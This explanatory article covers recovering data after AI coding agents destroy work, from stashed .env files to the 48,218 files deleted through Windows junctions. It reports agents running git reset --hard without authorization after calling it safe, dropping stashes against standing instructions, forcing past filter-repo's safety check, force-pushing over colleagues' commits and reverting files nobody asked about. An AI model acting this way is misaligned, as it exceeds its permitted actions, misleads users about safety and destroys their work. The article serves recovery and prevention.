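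The developer can rewrite the history and force-push the result, but this doesn't change copies other people have already made. The only reliable remedy is to replace the password. Losing `.env` usually means replacing the passwords too. Committing the file avoids that work after a deletion, but for most secrets this isn't worth the risk of letting strangers into the customer database.

The common advice to commit everything before an agent starts is safe only if `.gitignore` already covers every secret, and on Kunze's Pi it did not. If the agent had run `git add .` and committed instead of stashing, the credentials would have stayed on disk but also entered the history, and the next exchange between the two machines could have spread them.

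Two practices make losing `.env` less damaging. Many projects commit a file that lists the settings in `.env` without their values, so the developer knows what to replace. A developer can also run `git stash -a` and then `git stash apply`, which leaves a copy of `.env` in the local repository. An ordinary branch push does not send stashes, so the passwords stay on the machine. But the copy is lost if someone deletes `.git`, and anyone who copies the whole folder gets the passwords too.

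### Where a copy may survive outside git

When git has no copy of a file, editor history is often the best remaining way to recover it. Cursor's staff recommended its Timeline view to Prejsnar for the policy files, and staff in the June case noted that this local history includes files git doesn't track. It helps with files that someone edited and saved in the editor, such as `notes.md`. It is unlikely to have `dev.sqlite3`, which the shop program writes directly, or credentials that a program generated on another machine. The harness's own checkpoints are less likely to help in these cases, because in Cursor they do not cover the side effects of terminal commands.

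Operating-system snapshots cover a disk or folder, so they don't depend on which program changed the file. For files deleted by `git clean`, Cursor's staff suggested Windows Previous Versions and File History. These fail if nobody had turned them on, or if the system took no snapshot between the file's creation and deletion, which can happen when an agent writes a new module and deletes it within the same hour.

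File-recovery programs search the disk for deleted data that has not yet been overwritten. Akande writes, without giving figures, that they have usually recovered all or most of his lost files, though some can come back damaged or not at all. The chances of recovery fall as other programs write to the disk, so an agent that notices missing files and immediately starts regenerating them, as Prejsnar's did, may be overwriting the deleted data. Many solid-state drives also erase data soon after it is deleted.

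Credentials are often easier to replace than notes or databases, because a new value works as well as the old one. If `.env` is gone, the developer can set a new password for the customer database through the cloud provider and write a new file. This takes longer if nobody knows which settings the file contained, or if other programs used the same password and need updating. It doesn't work if the developer can no longer log in to the account that issues the password. And if `.env` held a key that the shop used to encrypt customer data, a new key won't decrypt that data.

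## Uncommitted edits to tracked files

Three hours of edits to `checkout.py` exist only on disk. Git tracks this file, unlike `notes.md` and `.env`, but git's latest copy is from this morning, before those edits.

Agents add to the amount of uncommitted work because they can change dozens of files between two commits, and some, such as OpenDev, have instructions not to commit unless the user asks. Until someone commits, a few git commands that developers and agents use every day can erase the whole session's work.

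### What restore, checkout and reset overwrite

Any one of these commands returns `checkout.py` to this morning's version:

```
git restore checkout.py
git checkout -- checkout.py
git reset --hard
```

The first two commands overwrite the file on disk with the staged version, here this morning's, as Git's manual explains for `git restore`. `git reset --hard` resets both the staging area and the working tree to the last commit, for every tracked file in the project. If twenty other files had uncommitted edits, you would lose those too.

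None of the three commands prompts for confirmation or saves a copy first. `git checkout main`, which switches branches, fails if it would overwrite uncommitted edits, but `git checkout main -- checkout.py` replaces the file without checking for them. Someone who has seen the first command fail could easily expect the second to fail too.

The commands differ more if the developer ran `git add checkout.py` after two hours and then kept working for a third:

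| Command | `checkout.py` on disk | Staged version | What git still has of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git restore checkout.py` or `git checkout -- checkout.py` | Two-hour version | Two-hour version | First two hours, staged |
| `git checkout HEAD -- checkout.py` | This morning's | This morning's | First two hours, in an unreachable object |
| `git reset --hard` | This morning's | This morning's | First two hours, in an unreachable object |
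| `git reset` | Three-hour version | This morning's | First two hours, in an unreachable object |
| `git stash` | This morning's | This morning's | All three hours, in the stash |

`git reset` without `--hard` leaves the files on disk alone, so the developer sees nothing missing. The gentler `git reset --keep` moves the branch to another commit but stops if that would overwrite a file with local changes.

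Running `git checkout` with a commit and a file name overwrites the uncommitted edits in that file, as `git reset --hard` does, and also replaces the staged version. StudioMeyer's *Safe AI rollback, never let Claude run git reset --hard for you*, which is written for beginners, lists the command as a safe way to go back because it leaves other files untouched.

### What git can still find

If nobody staged the edits, git has no object that contains them. The reflog doesn't help either. Running `git reset --hard` to the current commit adds an entry, but the commit ID is the same before and after, so the developer can see when the reset happened but not what it erased. Restoring a single file doesn't add an entry.

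Staged edits are easier to recover. After a hard reset, the blob with the two-hour version is still in `.git/objects`, but the staging area no longer points to it. Git calls such a blob dangling. According to Git's manual, `git fsck --lost-found` writes the contents of each dangling blob to a file in `.git/lost-found/other/`. Each file is named after its blob's object ID, because a blob doesn't record the original filename. The developer would search the files for a line they remember from the payment page and copy the right file back to `checkout.py`.

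A recipe in Packt's git cookbook stages the same file twice before committing, and `git fsck` then lists the first version as a dangling blob. If a developer or agent stages a file often, there may therefore be several old versions to choose from, until git prunes unreachable objects.

A stash is safer still, because its commit remains for a while even after `git stash drop`. A Baeldung tutorial shows that Git prints the commit's ID when it drops a stash, and `git stash apply` can restore the stash from that ID. If the agent dropped the stash, the ID may still be in the session's terminal output. If it isn't, `git fsck` can list the dropped stash as a dangling commit.

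A successful `git stash pop` also drops the stash entry after restoring the edits to disk. So if an agent stashes three hours of work, pops it and then runs `git reset --hard`, the work is still in an unreachable commit. Edits that have been stashed are therefore easier to recover than edits that never were, even when the stash list is empty.

### "Undo that" and other requests that end in a discard

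If the developer fixed a tax calculation in `checkout.py` by hand and the agent then broke the discount code, no ordinary git command automatically undoes just the agent's last change. A person can run `git restore -p` and choose which changes to discard, but they have to be able to tell the two edits apart. The agent could reverse its edit with its editing tool if the old text is still in its context. Running `git restore` on the whole file is simpler, but it also discards the tax fix.

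Claude Code issue 17190, which Jeff Kelling filed in January 2026, seems to be a case of this. According to StudioMeyer, a vague request to "undo" led the agent to run `git reset --hard`, and Kelling lost hours of work. Yurukusa gives a different account in *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory*, in which the developer asked to see the previous version of a file for comparison and lost four to six hours of uncommitted changes across several files.

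Both are retellings, and they agree on the command and the loss. They disagree about the request, which affects how bad the agent's choice was. If the developer said "undo that", the agent was right to discard something but discarded too much, whereas if the developer wanted to compare two versions, it shouldn't have changed anything on disk. Yurukusa suggests `git checkout` would have been the right command, but that would have overwritten the file the developer wanted to compare. `git show HEAD:checkout.py` prints the committed version without changing any files.

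In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, the user had edited ten tracked files, gave the agent the output of `git status` and told it not to commit some of them. The agent ran `git restore` on those files, though the user hadn't asked it to revert anything. One of the files, `Biblio/ref.bib`, had several new, uncommitted bibliography entries, and neither git nor Cursor's own history could recover them.

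No command is needed to leave a file out of a commit, because git only commits what someone has staged. If a file is already staged, `git restore --staged` takes its changes out of the next commit without changing the file on disk. The agent ran `git restore` without `--staged`, which overwrites the file on disk with the staged version. The entries can't have been staged, since the command would then have written them back.

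The agent may have taken the command from the prompt. When a tracked file has unstaged changes, `git status` prints the hint `use "git restore <file>..." to discard changes in working directory`. Older versions of git print `git checkout --` instead, as O'Reilly's *The three stages* shows. A user who pastes this output and asks the agent to leave some files out has put the file names next to a command that discards their unstaged changes. The hint isn't misleading, because it includes the word "discard", but it shows a destructive command to someone who only asked for a status.

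Cursor's staff called this a known issue. Another forum user doubted that it was a bug, because the command had run successfully. Git did work as intended, and the mistake was choosing that command.

A request to commit only some of the work can go wrong in much the same way. In *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, from May 2026, a Cursor user had about 20 changed files and asked for a pull request with only the user-interface changes. Composer 2, Cursor's own model, made the pull request and deleted the other changes, about three quarters of the progress in that thread. It could have staged, committed and pushed only the interface files, which would have left the other changes in place.

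When the user asked whether the wording of the request was to blame, Cursor's staff said no and suggested several ways to recover the work. `git stash list`, `git fsck --lost-found` and the editor's local history were sensible places to look. Their first suggestion, to find an earlier reflog entry and run `git checkout <hash> -- .`, was weaker. Reflog entries point to commits, so this only helps if the agent had committed the missing changes at some point. The command also overwrites tracked files throughout the current folder, including any uncommitted edits that had survived.

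Support staff for a coding agent recommended that, in future, the user run `git stash` or create a backup branch before asking the agent to do anything with git. But a new branch is only a new name for the current commit, so uncommitted edits stay in the same working tree, where a reset can still erase them. Since even support staff recommended a backup branch, it is not surprising that users overestimate what a branch protects.

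The user had already built what they described as a better solution and didn't try to recover anything. Losing an agent's edits can matter little, because the agent can often write them again, sometimes better. Manual edits are harder to replace. In *Prevent Claude Code git reset --hard Disasters*, Yurukusa mentions another Claude Code report, issue 37888, in which a checkout or restore destroyed manual edits to more than 30 files.

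### Merges, failed stashes and fresh starts

Many git operations are easier in a clean working tree, and discarding the uncommitted edits is the fastest way to get one. Yurukusa describes Claude Code resetting everything to start over after an approach runs into errors, and resetting to the remote's version instead of resolving a merge conflict. Yurukusa distributes tools that block such commands and so has a reason to make the problem sound common, but both situations follow naturally from how people use git.

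Git's own documentation teaches the habit of cleaning up with `git reset --hard`. In one example in the manual for `git reset`, a pull ends in conflicts and the command "clears the mess from the index file and the working tree". This is good advice if the working tree was clean before the pull. A later example starts with local edits in the working tree and uses `git reset --merge` instead, with a warning that a hard reset would discard them.

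Suppose the agent pulls a colleague's work into the shop while `checkout.py` has its three hours of uncommitted edits. Git allows this as long as the merge doesn't need to change that file. The merge then stops at a conflict between two committed versions of `app.py`. If the agent runs `git reset --hard`, it clears the conflict but also erases the edits to `checkout.py`, which had nothing to do with the conflict. `git reset --merge` would have cleared the conflict and kept those edits because they were unstaged, but it can discard staged edits.

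An agent may also see `git reset --hard` in Git's output. With the `-m` option, `git checkout` stashes local edits before it switches branches and tries to reapply them afterwards. If they conflict, Git prints a message that suggests running `git reset --hard` and later `git stash pop`. The hard reset is harmless here because the stash still has the edits. An agent that picks up only the first half of the advice, or applies it after an ordinary failed merge, has no such copy.

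Stashing by hand carries a similar risk. Suppose the agent stashes the edits to `checkout.py`, rewrites the same lines and runs `git stash pop`. The two versions conflict, so git keeps the stash entry. According to its manual, the user should resolve the conflict and then run `git stash drop`. If the agent runs `git reset --hard` instead, the developer can still recover the edits by popping the stash. But if the agent also drops the entry, the edits are no longer in the working tree or the stash list, and the developer has to find the dangling commit before git prunes it.

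According to Yurukusa, the agent in Claude Code issue 22638 ran `git stash drop` and lost three days of work, even though the project's `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent, said never to run that command. Yurukusa calls the loss permanent. It may have been by the time anyone looked, but `git fsck` could probably have found the dropped stash for some time after the command ran.

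Asking the agent about the command first doesn't always help, because a model that has misjudged what a command will do is likely to describe it wrongly too. In *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset*, Zhang cites issue 7232, in which Claude told the user that the operation was safe, then ran `git reset --hard` without authorization and destroyed hours of work.

*Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (yurukusa, 2026) describes three more people who independently reported, between 25 April and 8 May, that Claude Code had destroyed uncommitted work with git commands. They were using different versions, on both Windows and macOS, so a fault in one particular setup is unlikely to be the cause. These reports are little evidence of how often such losses happen, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without a loss or how many losses went unreported.

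In a 2026 release, Anthropic changed Claude Code's auto mode to block `git reset --hard`, `git checkout -- .`, `git clean -fd` and `git stash drop` when the user hasn't asked to discard local work. That should stop the reset in Yurukusa's version of issue 17190, where the developer only wanted to see a file. It might not help in StudioMeyer's version, because "undo" could count as asking to discard work. The release note doesn't list `git restore`, the command that removed the bibliography entries, but the model that reviews actions in auto mode might still classify it as causing the same kind of loss.

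### Cursor's unprompted stash

Edits can also be lost when nobody has asked for a git operation. Razumovskiy (2026), in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, reports that all uncommitted work from a session of about two and a half hours disappeared from disk on the evening of 28 March.

The agent had just spent seven minutes refactoring more than 25 files, and all the tests had passed. Razumovskiy then asked about a different bug. While the agent was only reading and searching files, the following happened within five seconds:

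- At 22:05:07, the editor's regular git check found modified files.
- At 22:05:10, a new stash recorded changes to 45 files, with 641 lines added and 183 deleted.
- At 22:05:11, the reflog gained the entry "reset: moving to HEAD".
- At 22:05:12, the editor's check found no modified files.

Razumovskiy's title describes two commands, but probably only `git stash` was run. `git reset HEAD` without `--hard` doesn't change files on disk, so it couldn't have removed the edits. `git stash` saves the edits and then resets the files itself, and the reflog entry for the reset has "git stash" where the user's name would normally be. A hard reset alone would have left the same clean working tree and reflog message, but it would have saved none of the edits, because none of the 45 files had staged changes.

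Cursor had summarized the earlier conversation to save space, so the agent no longer had its own changes in context and began to build on the old versions of the files. The longer this continues, the harder recovery gets, because new edits to the same lines will conflict with the stashed ones. Razumovskiy responded with a rule that makes the agent stop and warn the user whenever it finds a stash.

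Razumovskiy recovered the work. By the time Cursor's staff asked for details of the stash, someone had dropped it, but `git fsck` still found the commit, with its message and the full list of changes.

Staff wrote that Cursor's checkpoints are separate from git and use neither `git stash` nor `git reset`. They thought an internal workspace operation had run the stash command, called it a bug and said they were investigating, but they hadn't identified the operation by the end of the exchange. Razumovskiy's logs show that a stash occurred and exactly when, but they don't record which program ran it. The main evidence that Cursor was responsible is therefore the staff's judgment that this looked like a fault they had seen before.

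### The claim that Claude Code reset a repository every ten minutes

Another report from the same weekend had equally detailed evidence but blamed the wrong program. On 29 March 2026, mthwsjc_ (2026) posted *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* on the forum Hacker News, reporting that Claude Code ran this command every ten minutes. The post linked to Claude Code issue 40710.

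The evidence that Claude Code was causing the resets looked strong. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) lists more than 95 reflog entries at exact ten-minute intervals and describes a test in which a modified file reverted on schedule. The reporter had found no separate git process running at the time of the resets. Claude Code was the only program visibly working in the folder, and its compiled code contained functions for fetching from a remote.

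About three hours after the post, a commenter named Jarred replied that Claude Code has no code that runs this command. Jarred thought the developer had most likely scheduled a prompt telling Claude to refresh the repository every ten minutes. Bob's article, dated 30 March, nevertheless presents the original claim as fact and criticizes Anthropic's supposed design at length.

According to Zhang, the reporter later traced the resets to a separate tool they had built with GitPython, a Python library for working with git, and pointed at the folder where Claude Code was running. The tool hard-reset the folder each time it checked the remote. Jarred was right that Claude Code didn't contain the reset, but he was wrong about its source, which wasn't a scheduled prompt.

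The resets happened and uncommitted edits were lost, but the evidence couldn't link the resets to Claude Code. A reflog entry doesn't record which program made the change. The reporter saw no git process, but git commands can finish in a few hundredths of a second, so a monitor that checks at intervals can miss them. GitPython normally runs the installed git program, contrary to Zhang's suggestion that the reporter saw no git process because libraries such as GitPython don't start one.

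Bob recommends committing everything immediately to protect against such a reset. Committing does protect the edits, but a reset to `origin/main` also moves the local branch to the remote's version. Any unpushed commit then drops out of the branch, and the developer needs the reflog to find it.

Issues 7232 and 17190 describe Claude Code destroying work with hard resets, but in both cases the model chose a bad command during a task. These reports make the original story of a hidden timer sound plausible, and people still share it. A timer built into the program would have affected every user, including those who read each request before approving it.

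### When the edits are already gone

Sometimes restoring from git is the right response to an agent's mistake and work still goes missing. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity describes a Python command that was meant to rewrite about 54 C files:

```
open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))
```

Python opens the file for writing, which empties it, before reading it. The command therefore processed empty text and left many of the files with only a newline. The build had succeeded shortly before, so it gave no warning, and the harness's undo button had no visible effect. The user restored the repository from git and lost the uncommitted work.

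The edits in the emptied files were lost as soon as Python opened the files, before the restore, and git could recover only the last committed versions. Restoring the damaged files by name would have preserved any edits in files the command hadn't touched, while a hard reset of the whole repository would have erased them too. Someone facing a diff with 6,000 deleted lines could easily overlook this difference.

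The best remaining copy of an agent's edits may be in the harness's own records. In February 2026, Willison's computer crashed and restarted, and he lost a whole feature he had prototyped in a temporary folder. Claude Code extracted the code from its session logs and rebuilt the feature without using git. The same approach could recover edits to `checkout.py` after a hard reset.

Recovery from the agent's log works best for text the agent wrote itself. If the developer typed the tax fix by hand, the log contains it only if the agent read the file afterwards. If the agent changed files with a script, as Antigravity did, the log may contain the script but not the files it produced. An editor that still has `checkout.py` open is often a better source of hand-typed edits, because its undo history may go back to before the reset.

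## Damage to commits, branches and the repository itself

Git works best for recovering files that someone has just committed. In *Source file deletion*, a Cursor user reports committing three source files on a remote Linux machine and later finding them missing from disk. Git still had all three, and the user calls them "easily recoverable".

Nobody established what deleted the files. In the last prompt, the user had asked the agent to look up some jobs in a database, which gave it no reason to touch source files. The agent later suggested that something like `git restore` or `git checkout` had run, but Cursor's staff dismissed this as the model's guess. They still suspected a destructive git command and mentioned `git stash -u`, `git checkout` and `git clean -f`. Of these, only `git checkout` would normally delete a file whose current version is committed, and only when switching to a branch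 that doesn't have the file. But the user could restore the files without knowing the cause.

### A commit that deleted 876 files

Agents can also commit a deletion. This looks worse but is just as easy to reverse, because the previous commit still has the files.

*Claude Code ate my repo* describes an extreme case in which ten Claude Code sessions ran in one repository and shared its staging area, which git keeps in the file `.git/index`. The author had set up hooks, which are scripts the harness runs at fixed points. One hook staged every file Claude edited. When a session ended, another hook committed whatever was staged, with a message written by a model.

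One night the index file went missing or became corrupted, probably because two sessions were writing to it at once. The next `git add` found no index and created a new one that listed a single file, so the next commit contained only that file. By the author's count, the commit removed 876 files and 181,122 lines from the project.

The files were all still on disk, but git no longer tracked them. The model that wrote the commit message received only the list of deletions and described the commit as removing "archived logs and obsolete project files". The author noticed the problem because VS Code showed hundreds of changed files, and says the message alone would not have raised suspicion.

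The author got everything back by running `git checkout` from the parent commit. That command overwrites the files on disk with old versions, so it would have erased any edits made after the bad commit. Running `git restore --staged --source=03b2563~1 .`, where `03b2563` is the bad commit, would have put the 876 files back in the staging area without changing the files on disk.

### Recovering commits after a hard reset

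A hard reset can remove commits from a branch. *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?*, a tutorial on recovery, opens with an agent told to clean up the branch history before a pull request. The agent runs `git reset --hard` and reports success, but an hour-old commit is missing from the log.

Suppose this happens in the web shop. The developer has finally committed the work on `checkout.py`, in two commits, and the agent runs `git reset --hard HEAD~2`. The branch `main` now points to an older commit, the files on disk match it, and `git log` shows neither of the new commits. But `git reflog` does:

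```
4c1d9e2 HEAD@{0}: reset: moving to HEAD~2
b7f03aa HEAD@{1}: commit: Add refunds
92e6c18 HEAD@{2}: commit: Add discount codes
```

The top line is the reset, and the line below it shows where HEAD was just before. The developer runs `git branch rescue b7f03aa`, which creates a branch at the newer commit and also brings back its parent, the older one. After checking that `rescue` has the right work, the developer runs `git merge rescue`. If nobody has committed since the reset, this moves `main` forward to where it was.

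The tutorial also gives a shortcut, `git reset --hard b7f03aa`. It is fine in a clean working tree, but it erases any edits the agent or the developer has made to files since the first reset.

Even without the reflog, the commits are usually still there. *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a chapter of Git's official handbook, recovers two commits after a hard reset and then deletes `.git/logs`, the folder that holds the reflog. `git fsck --full` still lists the newer commit as dangling. It doesn't list the older one, because the newer commit points to it. The output is only a list of IDs, so in a busy repository the developer may have to run `git show` on quite a few of them to find the right one.

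The same methods work after a rebase, which copies a branch's commits onto a new starting point and leaves the originals behind. Carbon Five's *Don't Fear the Rebase* recommends `git fsck --no-reflogs` for a mistake noticed only weeks later. By default, `git fsck` doesn't report a commit as dangling if a reflog entry still leads to it. This option makes it report those commits too, which can be quicker than reading through weeks of reflog entries.

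### How long git keeps dropped commits

Git deletes old objects through garbage collection (`git gc`). Some everyday commands start it automatically, but only when the repository passes a threshold, which Git's handbook puts at around 7,000 loose objects (each stored in its own file) or more than 50 packfiles (each holding many objects). A commit that changes one file in the top folder writes three objects: a blob, a tree and the commit itself. At that rate, reaching 7,000 would take over 2,300 commits, so a small project may go a long time without a collection.

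When garbage collection does run, it "tries very hard" to keep every object still referenced in the repository, according to Git's documentation, so a dropped commit is safe until its reflog entry expires. A reflog entry lasts 90 days by default, according to Git's manual. *Recovery techniques*, a set of notes on repairing repositories, puts the limit at 30 days for entries that lead to commits no longer on the branch. Git does not prune (delete) objects that nothing refers to until they are two weeks old.

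| What git is keeping | Default period | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reflog entry for a commit still on the branch | 90 days | `gc.reflogExpire` |
| Reflog entry for a commit no longer on the branch | 30 days | `gc.reflogExpireUnreachable` |
| Object that nothing refers to | 2 weeks | `gc.pruneExpire` |

In the shop's repository, the reflog entry for the hard reset records where `main` was before, so the two dropped commits are safe for about 30 days. After that, the next garbage collection can delete them. A version of `checkout.py` that someone staged but never committed has no reflog entry, so only the two-week period protects it once it leaves the staging area.

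Anyone can skip these waiting periods by running `git reflog expire --expire=now --all` and then `git gc --prune=now`, which together delete every dropped commit at once. People run these commands to shrink a repository or remove a password from it, and an agent asked to free up disk space could easily run them too.

*Recovery techniques* suggests trying `git gc --prune=now` when objects are corrupted. This is risky because the command deletes any dangling commit that has no reflog entry, and the same notes explain how to rescue those commits with `git fsck`. It is much safer to copy the whole `.git` folder before trying any repair. The notes also show how to extend both reflog expiry periods to a year, which has little downside apart from using more disk space.

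### Deleted branches

Deleting a branch removes its name but not its commits. `git branch -d` fails if the branch has unmerged work, but `git branch -D` skips that check. When either command succeeds, git prints the ID of the commit that the branch pointed to. In the example in *The reference log reflog*, the message is `Deleted branch topic1 (was bf8b8cf)`, so `git branch topic1 bf8b8cf` would restore the branch. When an agent deletes a branch, this message is normally in the session's terminal output.

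If the output of the command that deleted the branch is gone, the developer has to use HEAD's reflog, because git deletes a branch's own reflog along with the branch. HEAD's reflog has an entry for each time someone committed on the branch or switched to or from it in that folder.

Restoring a deleted branch from the ID that git printed works well for a recent branch but badly for an old one. Suppose nobody has touched a branch called `gift-cards` for two months. Git keeps all its commits while the branch exists. When an agent deletes it, HEAD's reflog entries for those commits are already past the 30-day limit, so the next garbage collection can remove both the entries and the commits, leaving the ID useless.

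An agent tidying a repository is most likely to delete old branches. *HYCU Found 30+ Ways to Destroy a Git Repo* (Smith, 2026) reports that the backup company HYCU has catalogued more than 30 ways to lose or alter repository data. HYCU counts five as specific to agents, including a cleanup agent that deletes branches because they look stale. The company sells protection against such losses, but its research head told Smith that the mechanics are "almost all classic". People have long deleted stale branches, but an agent can delete a whole list of them overnight.

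*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), a study of public incident reports, describes a developer who wrote deny rules to stop Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, from deleting branches or running other dangerous commands. The tool listed 14 of these rules as active, but the agent still deleted a local branch twice. Another contributor reproduced the fault and found that the program loaded the rules but didn't apply them to shell commands. If someone has pushed a deleted branch, recovering it doesn't depend on the reflog.

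The developer restored the branch from the remote copy after another safeguard had failed completely. Unpushed commits could probably have been recovered through the reflog, since the handbook gives force-deleting a branch as a typical reason to use it, so Yan's claim that unpushed work could not have been restored is too strong. Restoring from the remote was still easier, and it would have worked even months later.

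### Force-pushes and other people's commits

Once a bad commit is on the remote, the safest way to undo it is usually `git revert`, which adds a new commit that makes the opposite changes, so other people's copies of the branch still match its history. *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* explains how to do this for a merged pull request, where the developer must add `-m 1` to keep the main branch's side. Git still treats the reverted commits as merged, so if the developer later repairs the feature branch and merges it again, the original work won't come back unless they revert the revert first.

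An agent may instead reset or rebase the branch, find that it can no longer push, and force the push through. Suppose Ana and Ben both work on the web shop and both have commits A and B. Ben adds C and D and pushes them. Ana's agent, which hasn't fetched Ben's work, adds E and tries to push. The push fails. The agent should fetch and merge Ben's commits, but it runs `git push --force`:

```
remote main before:   A --- B --- C --- D
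remote main after:    A --- B --- E
```

Ben's two commits are no longer on the remote branch, but they still exist elsewhere:

| Place | Does it have C and D? |
|---|---|
| Ben's laptop | Yes, on his `main` |
| Ana's laptop | No, because it never fetched them |
| Hosting service | Probably for a while, but not on `main` |
| Other laptops and build servers | Only those that fetched them before the force-push |

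Ben can fix this without another force-push by running `git pull --no-rebase`, which merges E into his `main`, and then pushing. The remote then has C, D and E.

Ben could also lose C and D from his own `main` without noticing. Some developers set git to rebase whenever they pull. Git then treats commits that have disappeared from the remote branch as withdrawn on purpose, and can remove them from the local branch too. His reflog would still have them, but he'd need to realize that something was missing.

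For this situation, Compile N Run's *Git data recovery* recommends looking up the earlier position of `origin/main` in the reflog. `origin/main` is the local record of where the remote's branch was when the repository last contacted the remote. This lookup finds D on Ben's laptop but at best B on Ana's, because her repository never had the later commits. A developer who searches only the machine the damage came from could therefore wrongly conclude that the work is gone.

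`--force-with-lease` would have stopped the agent's push in this example. It allows a force-push only if the remote branch still matches the local repository's last record of it, which in Ana's repository was B. But if the agent had run `git fetch` first and then ignored the result, the check would have passed. Adding `--force-if-includes` covers that case by checking that the local branch has incorporated the fetched commits.

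Smith points out that the hosting service can't distinguish a correct force-push from a disastrous one. Developers often force-push their own feature branches after a rebase, and usually nobody loses anything.

### Rewriting the whole history

Rebasing replaces some commits on one branch. A full rewrite replaces commits throughout the repository, usually to remove a large file or a secret.

A tool that removes a file from git history also has to replace the later commits, because each commit's ID depends on the ID of the commit before it. Suppose someone committed `.env` in the shop's third commit. Removing the file changes that commit's tree, so the tree gets a new ID. The commit contains the tree's ID, so its own ID changes too. The fourth commit contains the third's ID, so its ID also changes, and so on up to the latest. The tool therefore writes a new chain of commits and moves the branches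 to it.

The password would stay in the repository if even one branch still pointed to the old chain of commits. A full rewrite therefore moves every branch and tag, including any backup branches.

*How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a case in which a developer asked Claude Code to remove a file completely from the history. The agent made a branch called `backup/pre-history-rewrite` and then ran `git filter-repo`, a separate tool for rewriting history. Afterwards, 7 of about 32 commits remained, the project's tests wouldn't start, and `main` and the backup branch pointed to the same commit. The agent immediately reported the loss and said it had combined two filtering operations without checking how they would interact.

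`git filter-repo` normally stops unless the repository looks like a fresh clone, which suggests that the original is safe elsewhere. The agent overrode this check with `--force`, but the developer had never pushed the project, so there was no original elsewhere.

The reflog can't be used to recover old commits after a full rewrite with `git filter-repo`. The command clears the reflog and runs garbage collection without the usual waiting periods, so that a secret someone wants removed doesn't stay in the repository for another month. An ordinary rebase leaves the old commits in place, as does `git filter-branch`, git's older rewriting command. According to git's handbook, `git filter-branch` saves the branches' old positions under `.git/refs/original`, and the user has to delete those and the reflog by hand. In the handbook's example, the unwanted file was still among the loose objects even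 after those deletions and a garbage collection.

The developer now instructs agents to name a single branch with the `--refs` option, which would have left the backup branch unchanged, and to make a backup outside the repository where possible. The developer expects a model to ignore these instructions sometimes, and has also added a hook to block the dangerous commands.

### Rebuilding the project from session logs

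The developer recovered the project because Claude Code had written nearly all of it and logged every step. The logs contained the text of each file the agent wrote, each edit, the contents of files it had read, and every shell command.

Replaying the writes and edits in order missed changes the developer had made by hand in VS Code and files that shell commands had generated. The snapshots that Claude Code keeps for its rewind feature were also incomplete and didn't always have the latest version of a file. Combining all these sources worked much better, and after a few hours of guiding the agent, the developer recovered the files, most of them in full.

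Recovering the git history took another three days. The logs included the original `git commit` commands, so the developer built a tool that uses Claude to choose which old commands to rerun, then runs them in order. In tests on three projects with intact histories, eight of nine runs reproduced the files exactly. The commit IDs also matched if the author details and time zone were the same, because a commit's ID depends only on what the commit contains.

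*How I recovered code that Claude lost* states that the tool works only for projects that Claude Code built from start to finish. A single push before the rewrite would have saved several days' work.

### Losing the .git folder

Recovery through the reflog or `git fsck` depends on the data in `.git`, which is an ordinary folder. Git marks the object files inside it as read-only, but this does little to prevent a forced delete. Unless a sandbox protects the folder, as Codex's does by default, an agent that can delete project files can also delete the history.

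How much this matters depends on which part is lost:

| Deleted part of `.git` | What is lost | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| `index` | The staging area | `git reset` rebuilds it from the last commit |
| `logs` | The reflog | `git fsck` can still find dropped commits |
| `refs/heads` | Branch names | The reflog or `git fsck` has the commit IDs |
| `objects` | The commits and file contents | Only another copy helps |

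If only `.git` is deleted, the working tree is untouched and the program still runs, so the developer may not notice until the next git command fails. If there is a remote, they can clone it to a new folder and move the clone's `.git` into the project. This restores the pushed commits, but not stashes, unpushed branches or the old reflog. *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* notes that a fresh clone's reflog is empty.

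Running `rm -rf shop` from the folder above deletes the working tree and `.git` together.

### The 48,218 files deleted through Windows junctions

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit losing both a working project and its git data in 103 seconds. The post had been deleted by 25 September, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

The fullest retelling is in Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something.' Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files"). The developer had asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project on the same Windows machine. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

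The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. They let the mirror show the project's files without storing a second copy. A script that deletes a mirror should remove each junction without deleting the folder it points to. This script followed the junctions and deleted the live project.

The script logged 55,550 deleted files. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror and the other 48,218 to the live project. The script also deleted files in `.git`, so the live project's count may include some of git's own files.

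The whole account, including the file counts, the time and the explanation about junctions, comes from the developer's post. Antipov notes that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the project analyzed historical stock-options data, but it credits TechRadar, so it is not independent confirmation. The mechanism is at least plausible, because scripts that follow links while deleting are a long-known hazard.

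SC Media UK also calls the file history unrecoverable, whereas Antipov says only that the script damaged it. The severity would depend on which files were lost. After a garbage collection, most of a project's history is often in one large packfile. Most of the commits survived if that file did. Otherwise, even a few thousand surviving loose objects might be of little use.

According to Antipov, the developer admitted to having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. An older copy may have existed, in which case the developer could have recovered the project as of the last push.

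### "You should have used git"

Reddit users responding to the post criticized the lack of remote backups and, according to SC Media UK, stressed the importance of "version control systems like GitHub". The second criticism confuses git with GitHub. The developer was already using git, and the script also destroyed git's data. Committing more often would not have changed that, because the new commits would have been stored in the same folder.

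The criticism about remote backups is fair. Claude Code deleted files on one machine, so commits pushed to GitHub would have survived, and the developer could have cloned them within minutes. But pushing would not have saved uncommitted edits or ignored files, which may well have included years of options prices.

Users of other agents get the same advice. Saw_Moe reported on Google's AI developer forum that Antigravity had deleted a whole `webapp` folder while trying to remove one conflicting folder inside it. The agent had used `rd /s /q`, a Windows command that deletes a folder and its contents without a confirmation prompt. The reply included an apology and advice to "always use git with agentic workflows".

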